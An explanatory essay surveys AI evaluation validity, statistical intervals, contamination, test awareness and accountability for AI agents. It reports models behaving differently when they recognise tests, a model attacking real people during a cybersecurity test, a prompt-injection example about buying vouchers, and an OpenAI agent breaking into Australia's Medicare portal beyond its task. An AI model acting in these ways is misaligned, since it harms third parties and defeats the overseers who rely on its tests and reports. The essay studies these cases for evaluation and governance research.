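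Alaa and colleagues also point out that α is barely higher than overall hospital accuracy, and conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the exam. PMY MedLlama answered three quarters of the questions correctly, so its overall hospital accuracy mostly reflects the same cases as its α. It makes more sense to compare α with accuracy on the cases whose exam question the model got *wrong*. If every matched case counts equally, the table implies

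(0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45) / 0.25 = 0.09

or about 9%, against 45% where the model got the question right. For GPT-4 the same calculation gives about 26% against 29%. MedQA therefore seems to show fairly well which topics some models know, even though it ranks the models badly.

GPT-4's poor result is hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer on real notes, and a refusal is different from a wrong diagnosis. Hospital notes also lack answer options, and all the models did worse on MedQA as the number of options grew. The notes contained far more medical concepts than the exam's descriptions, and MedQA overrepresents diagnosis relative to real clinical work. The paper acknowledges that two cases with the same correct answer may be clinically quite different, and it presents the experiment as a proof of concept. The models are now old, so the results are evidence about the exam but little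 evidence of what current models could do for patients.

Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to check public benchmarks against their own records and publish how well each benchmark predicts performance on real cases, without the records leaving the hospital. But a hospital that does this has to run models on its records anyway, so it could publish those results instead. The benchmark saves effort only when researchers later use it to test new models, and only if exam scores relate to performance in practice in the same way for those models. The difference between GPT-4 and PMY MedLlama suggests that this relationship may not hold.

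Critics of medical benchmarks want to replace them with studies of whether a model improves doctors' decisions, or with simulated conversations with patients. The paper argues that few researchers can deploy a model in a health system, and that a simulator is another constructed test whose validity must also be checked.

### How much a small test can show

Even a valid test has a limited number of questions, and a model might have been lucky with them. Researchers who report this uncertainty usually give a 95% confidence interval. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard interval is

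p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many current tests are too small for the theorem to be reliable. Expert-written questions are expensive, so a benchmark may have only a few dozen per task.

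As an illustration, suppose a model gets 47 of 50 questions right. The standard interval runs from about 0.874 to 1.006, although no model can be right more than 100% of the time. A method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids this. The standard formula takes the observed score and estimates the spread of results from it. Wilson's method works out which true accuracies could plausibly have produced the score, using the spread that each of those accuracies would cause. With z = 1.96, the interval is

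[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 47 out of 50, Wilson's interval runs from about 0.838 to 0.979. The problem is clearer with a perfect score of 20 out of 20, where the standard interval runs from 1 to 1, as if the test had proved that the model never fails, while Wilson's runs from 0.84 to 1. Bowyer and his co-authors show this happening on a real 20-question test, in which models spell out strings of letters using 26 software tools, one for each letter.

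They also ran simulations in which they knew the true accuracy, drawing 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generating 200 sets of results for each, for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The paper calls this "fairly catastrophic", which is too strong for a shortfall of 2.5 points, but smaller tests do much worse. When all accuracies are equally likely, so are all scores. A ten-question test has eleven possible scores, and two, 0 and 10, give an interval with no width, so the standard method must miss the true accuracy at least 18% of the time on tests of that size.

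The paper recommends either Wilson's method or a Bayesian one. The simplest Bayesian version treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test and updates on the results, which for 47 correct answers out of 50 gives almost the same interval as Wilson's. The simulations favor this method because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same distribution it assumes. When they reran the simulations with models that tended to be good or bad, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones. Wilson's method makes no such assumption and also performed well.

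Bayesian methods are more useful when the questions are not independent. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get all ten wrong, so the test contains less information than its length suggests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies a similar concern to planning tests. In the simulations, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups of questions gave reliable intervals at every test size. The paper also recommends Bayesian methods for comparing two models on a small set of questions.

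The main objection is that the standard formula works well enough when its assumptions hold. Bowyer and colleagues agree, but reply that nobody knows in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods take a few lines of code and do no worse on large tests. Their reply is convincing for simple accuracy scores. But all these intervals account only for chance in the choice of questions, so a correct interval for a MedQA score still does not show how well a model would work with patients.

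### Comparing models with people

Developers often compare a model's score with a human one, for instance to claim that the model performs at expert level. The human score needs as much scrutiny as the model's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test.

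These details can reverse a conclusion. If a model scores 60% with a search engine and biologists score 50% without one, the search engine may explain the whole gap. If only eight biologists took part, one unusually good or bad participant could move their average by several points. The standard allows developers to omit a human comparison when it is inappropriate or infeasible, but they should then explain why and offer another reference point, such as experts' judgement or earlier models' scores.

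*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could close many of them by copying each other's best practices. Better reporting would not by itself produce better comparisons, since a developer could disclose that its "experts" were five students, but it would at least show readers which comparisons not to rely on.

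### Questions the model has already seen

Human candidates rarely see the exact exam questions beforehand, but an LLM may have been trained on them, because developers use huge amounts of text from the internet, including published tests. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI reported no contamination when it tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the site Codeforces, but users later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

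Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, recount this case and argue that a developer that publishes a score on a public test should also publish how much of the test appeared in the training data, or release the data so that others can check. Among the flagship models of 30 developers, with results from before September 2024, they found enough information about overlap for only nine. Four of those had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test material.

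Developers usually measure overlap by searching the training data for strings of consecutive words from the test. Such searches miss translations and paraphrases and flag harmless matches. In one large open dataset, Zhang and colleagues found a leaked algebra question from a widely used benchmark and stock phrases that any law school exam might contain.

They compare their rule that developers report the overlap between training and test data to the norm that statisticians report confidence intervals. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because there is no agreed formula for overlap and the rule lets each developer choose its own. They tried to introduce a shared protocol, which interested Meta, Cohere and Writer but did not spread because developers had too little incentive to adopt it. Even if every developer measured overlap the same way, the figure would not show how much the overlap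 raised a model's score. If a tenth of the test questions leaked into the training data, the model might have gained ten points or nothing, depending on whether it could have answered them anyway.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, consider a published test beyond repair. They would treat test data as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. In their view the field should instead rely on competitions, where many teams face the same new questions at the same time. They describe several designs that keep the answers out of the training data:

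- In a contest on predicting what proteins do, 1,625 teams submitted predictions before laboratories had determined the answers.
- For a mathematics contest, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems.
- In a programming contest, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software bugs that people had reported in the meantime.

Almost all the authors work for Kaggle, a Google-owned company that runs such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But they are open about how often competitions go wrong. In one contest to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so competitors could work out the answers from the timestamps.

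In the paper's Alternative Views section, Sculley and colleagues argue that the steady flow of new public benchmarks does not supply enough fresh questions, because each benchmark loses its value on publication. They also reject the idea that companies should just test models on their own tasks, because the field would then lose shared knowledge about why models succeed or fail.

Comparing models over time is a harder problem for competitions. A model released next year cannot take part in this year's contest, and by the time it answers the old questions, they are no longer new. Sculley and colleagues accept this and would give up some reproducibility. The safest contests also require teams to hand over their models to be run offline, which the developer of a closed commercial model may refuse to do. Fresh questions can also still be poor ones, since new licensing exam questions would solve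 MedQA's contamination problem without making the exam any more like work in a hospital.

Fresh questions are the better safeguard for choosing between models available today, because they do not require trust in the developer. Anyone tracking progress over several years on a fixed test still needs the overlap figures. Zhang and colleagues present their rule as an addition to fresh and private tests.

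### When a model recognises the test

All these proposals assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which later research gives reasons to doubt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Given a random prompt of each kind, a simple classifier trained on that activity could pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being in a test.

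The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures that Anthropic published about its own models. In 43% of automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

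*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognises a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The effect may also be small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise did. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so what it says is only part of the evidence.

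If a model behaves well only in tests, better confidence intervals do not help, because a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. Better reporting of human comparisons does not help either. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists remembered benchmarks among the clues that let a model recognize a test, so new questions help a little. But a model can also infer from context that it is being tested, for example when a new question is recognizable as a competition problem.

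The most relevant remedy is to compare test results with real cases, as Alaa and colleagues did for MedQA. This is practical for common behaviour, such as giving wrong medical advice, but much harder for rare and dangerous behaviour, which evaluators want to find before anyone uses the model.

Evaluators can still learn from bad behaviour in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important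 evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence of safety. Monitoring models after release may not make up for this, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

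## Who should answer for AI systems

Even a test with good construct validity does little for the public if only the developer may run it. Access is part of the larger problem of accountability, and papers at ICML 2025 addressed three separate questions about it: who may inspect an AI system, on whose authority it acts, and which law applies when it does harm. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a court may know who sent an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as using websites on someone's behalf) and still find no law that makes the sender pay for the harm it causes.

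### Who may inspect a system

Researchers have to ask a chatbot for hate speech to find out whether it will write any, but developers' terms of service usually forbid this. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a paper from the first ICML position track, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research.

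They asked developers for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers, for example under US laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and stay away from other people's data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

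Much of the other evidence in the paper comes from informal conversations among researchers, who would benefit from these protections. This evidence also leaves out people who never started because of the rules, so it can't show how much research the rules prevented. But OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, so at least one large developer found part of the idea workable.

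At ICML 2025, Longpre and some of the same co-authors went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports and shared disclosure channels as well as legal protection. A standard report can require details such as the model version and the exact prompt, which make it easier for a developer to reproduce a failure. Shared channels matter because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's, and the person who discovers it may not know whom to tell.

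The model for this is software security. Companies used to threaten people who found bugs in their products, and sometimes still do, but many now pay for bug reports. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged". When Longpre and colleagues wrote their first paper, several AI developers already had similar programmes, but mostly for traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts.

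The analogy with software security has limits. A programmer can usually reproduce a software bug and fix the faulty lines, whereas an LLM may fail only once in fifty attempts, and retraining it can change its behaviour elsewhere. People also disagree about whether a biased or offensive answer is a flaw. The biggest difference is that a successful test of an AI model may produce something dangerous. A researcher can show that a bank's login is insecure without taking any money, but one who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon then has the instructions. Some output, particularly certain images, is illegal to generate even for research, and a company's promise not to sue cannot prevent criminal prosecution.

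Developers can reasonably object that they can't easily tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, so an attacker who broke the rules would gain nothing. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which a company can take its time over, but it is less convincing for suspensions, because the company has to decide while the suspicious requests are still arriving. The paper therefore suggests that universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals. Advance approval would be harder to get for people without an institution, possibly including the artist whom Midjourney suspended.

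In July 2026 Illinois adopted a law that requires annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first US state law to require them. Developers can't opt out of these audits the way they can withdraw a voluntary promise to researchers. Auditors may also see internal records that no outsider with an ordinary account could reach. But a yearly audit can miss a flaw that appears a week later, and a small team will not think of everything that outside researchers try. Longpre and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest when companies select their own auditors. An audit law works better alongside a safe harbour, because auditors can use outside researchers' reports to decide where to look.

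### On whose authority an agent acts

Inspecting an agent can show what it is capable of, but the operator of a website it visits also needs to know who sent it and what it is allowed to do. Two existing standards handle similar problems for people. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to their account at another, for example to let a calendar app read an airline itinerary. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth 2.0 to confirm who the user is through a provider such as Google.

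South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending both standards to AI agents. ICML's *Oral 2B Positions* lists their talk under the title *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*. Suppose Maria wants an agent to book her a return flight for at most $400. She could give it her card number and tell it to respect the budget, but then her money would depend entirely on the agent's reliability. Under the proposal, the booking would go roughly like this:

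1. Maria logs in to her usual provider, which issues an *ID token*, a signed digital record of who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent receives its own *agent-ID token*, which can also describe its abilities and limitations. The company that supplies the agent could do this step automatically.
3. She writes in ordinary language what the agent may do. An LLM translates this into fixed rules: one named booking site, one flight, no more than $400, valid until Friday. Maria checks the rules and corrects them if necessary.
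4. She signs a *delegation token*, which contains the rules and refers to the other two tokens.
5. The agent presents its credentials to the booking site. The site verifies them with the provider and checks the purchase against the rules. If everything matches, it charges the card that Maria has stored there.
6. The site records the purchase under the agent's identifier, so that Maria can trace it later.

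Suppose the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to buy $2,000 of gift vouchers, an attack called prompt injection. The agent may be fooled, but the booking site will refuse the purchase because ordinary software, not the agent, enforces the limit. The scheme helps much less if the agent books the wrong weekend for $380. South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits on resources such as websites, files and money, because rules about how to do a task well are hard to express precisely.

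The human check in step 3 can also fail. Maria may miss a translation error, and if the system asks for approval too often, she may start clicking "yes" without reading. Other drawbacks include repeated logins for different services and less privacy, since the login provider can see which services her agent uses.

Later work suggests that the standards still need considerable changes. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person consents at the time and that permission is delegated only once. If Maria's agent asks a second agent to find a hotel, the hotel has to verify a chain of permissions, which no widely deployed token format can prove. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025) had already proposed a way to represent and check such a chain in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, so part of the remaining difficulty is getting companies to agree on a format and use it.

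Tokens can also make legal responsibility clearer. Under the US doctrine of apparent authority, a person can be bound by a representative's actions if an outsider reasonably believes the person authorised them. With a delegation token, the booking site does not need to guess what Maria authorised. South and colleagues also discuss the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. This could help Maria if the site had agreed to check her token but sold the vouchers without doing so.

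Courts can sometimes assign responsibility without any of this. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline argued it was not liable, but the judge held it responsible because the chatbot was part of its website. Tokens are more useful when one party owns the agent and another owns the website.

### Testing the scheme on the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands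 on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

A delegation token would probably not have stopped the agent. The booking site in Maria's case checks a token before it charges her card, but the Medicare server carried out the agent's instructions without checking who had sent them. A list of approved websites might not have helped either, because a list for research on medical spending would probably include the official source of Medicare statistics. The token could have limited the agent to reading public data, but the server would have had to enforce that limit, and its security failed. South and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can depend on outside parties in this way.

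The scheme could have helped more with detection. If OpenAI's systems had attached an identifier to all the agent's requests, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have traced the strange ones to OpenAI in June, provided someone was reading the logs. The failed attempts at the first agency might have served as a warning. OpenAI documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

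According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. No login standard can fix that delay. The shared disclosure channel that Longpre and his co-authors recommend for AI flaws might have brought the email to the right people faster, but it could not have made OpenAI send it in August. A government would need a reporting deadline with penalties to compel that.

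### Whether the agent serves its user

Maria's token proves that she sent the agent, but it doesn't prove that the agent is working for her. If a $320 flight and a $390 flight suit her equally well, but the agent's developer earns a commission on the $390 one, the agent can book that one without breaking any rule. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) worry about this kind of divided loyalty.

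Kapoor and colleagues expect companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta, or newer ones seeking a similar position, to control the first successful agents. These "platform agents" would know their users far better than today's advertising systems do, and could steer them towards particular products or opinions. Users would also find it hard to leave, because a new agent would lack years of knowledge about them. The researchers want developers to build "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for the user and run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

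Kapoor and colleagues call for publicly supported AI models and computing power, because a platform company could withdraw a model that competitors use against it. They want regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and independent clearing houses to check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. They also want agents to carry credentials, and cite South and colleagues on how to provide them. The two proposals are only partly compatible, because a scheme that relies on Google to vouch for every agent would give a platform company another source of information about its users. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, which would make it harder for the services to compare records but add complexity.

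Kapoor and colleagues consider serious objections. Hundreds of millions of people already use platforms' chatbots because they are convenient, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and a company that starts out loyal to users may not stay loyal when it needs money. They reply that even partial progress towards advocates is worthwhile. They also call advocates, with suitable safeguards, a "pareto improvement", which strictly means that someone gains and nobody loses. This claim is too strong, because platforms would lose revenue and people who now use free services funded by advertising might have to start paying.

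Regulators may be able to address some blocking of users' agents without a new law. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could act against platforms that secretly slow down or refuse these agents, because customers who knew might have paid for a different service.

### Which law applies

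*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) recommends drawing on two decades of arguments about Facebook, Twitter and similar companies. AI developers and social media companies both control what content people see, and neither group explains its decisions well. But social media companies mostly remove posts after publication, when people can notice, while AI developers shape an answer before the user sees it. This makes the case for outside scrutiny stronger for chatbots.

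Appel draws four lessons for regulators and companies:

- They should counter both bias and the perception of bias, through transparency, researcher access, independent oversight and public participation.
- They should pay for staff who work on specific problems, such as elections and the wellbeing of young people.
- They should support social science research on how people and AI systems affect one another.
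- They should hire and consult people outside the United States.

Social media companies offered data to researchers, but the programmes were imperfect, and some researchers lost access. Appel concludes that a good programme needs enough staff and money, stable access and a guaranteed right to publish. The idea of a safe harbour also came from social media research, and Longpre and colleagues later applied it to AI. Appel cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of social media companies, as an example of compulsory oversight.

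The record on bias shows why comparing AI with social media needs care. Appel reports that there was no evidence of anti-conservative bias on social media, whereas several studies found that chatbots leaned left. Openness might calm suspicions that are unfounded, but a developer whose model has a measured bias has to change the model. Social media also offers few clear successes to copy. Facebook set up an oversight board, and critics responded by founding "The Real Facebook Oversight Board" to demand more independence. Appel, who discloses having worked on two research projects with Meta, Facebook's parent company, accepts that self-regulation did not always work. The paper is also about content, so it has little to offer on an agent that breaks into a server, because social networks rarely had to deal with posts that acted on their own.

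In *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety*, Booth (2025) argues that existing American consumer protection laws, if governments enforce and strengthen them, give companies a reason to build safer AI. She values new laws written specifically for AI safety but thinks they are hard to write and easy to evade. She responds to people who regard consumer protection as red tape that it has already restrained some bad practices in AI, and that Americans' readiness to sue makes it a powerful tool.

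The main federal rule is section 5 of the FTC Act. As *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* explains, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a reasonable consumer in a way that affects a decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test is tied to a particular technology, so a company can't avoid the rule by changing how its model works. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) applies the ban on deception to chatbots that make false statements, including in fields such as tax preparation and healthcare, and cites FTC guidance that a disclaimer may not be enough to correct a misleading message.

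This breadth also makes the law vague. In a joint comment to the FTC, the digital rights group EFF (2026) criticised the agency's standard of meeting consumer expectations as ill-defined. An LLM reproduces patterns in text, which is different from getting facts right, and users may expect different degrees of accuracy from the same chatbot. Consumer Reports also warns that existing law largely assumes a person starts each transaction, so it fits poorly when an agent starts and completes one alone. If Maria's agent books the wrong weekend, it is unclear whether she consented to the purchase.

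A more basic objection to Booth's position is that many victims of AI are not consumers. Services Australia had not bought anything from OpenAI when the agent broke into its portal, and the agent was not a product on sale. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are not covered as consumers either, which is why Hazra and her co-authors wanted pro-worker governance. Consumer law is best suited to harms that customers suffer and can prove, and it usually applies after the harm has occurred, so it is a poor fit for a catastrophe that may leave nobody to compensate.

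Enforcement also depends on politics. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) describes how the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for rolling back rules on AI companies. State laws provide some protection if the FTC reduces enforcement. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, doubts that the FTC Act overrides state consumer protection law, so states could probably continue to enforce their own rules.

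By early October 2026, an FTC spokesperson had confirmed to CBS News that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) recounts both steps and, citing Curi's source, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Less than two weeks later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

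The inquiry supports Booth's claim that a regulator can investigate AI safety under existing laws. But it does not establish that any company broke the law, or yet show that enforcement makes AI safer. The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it may compare what the companies promised with what they did. If it punishes only broken promises, a company could comply either by improving its safeguards or by promising less.
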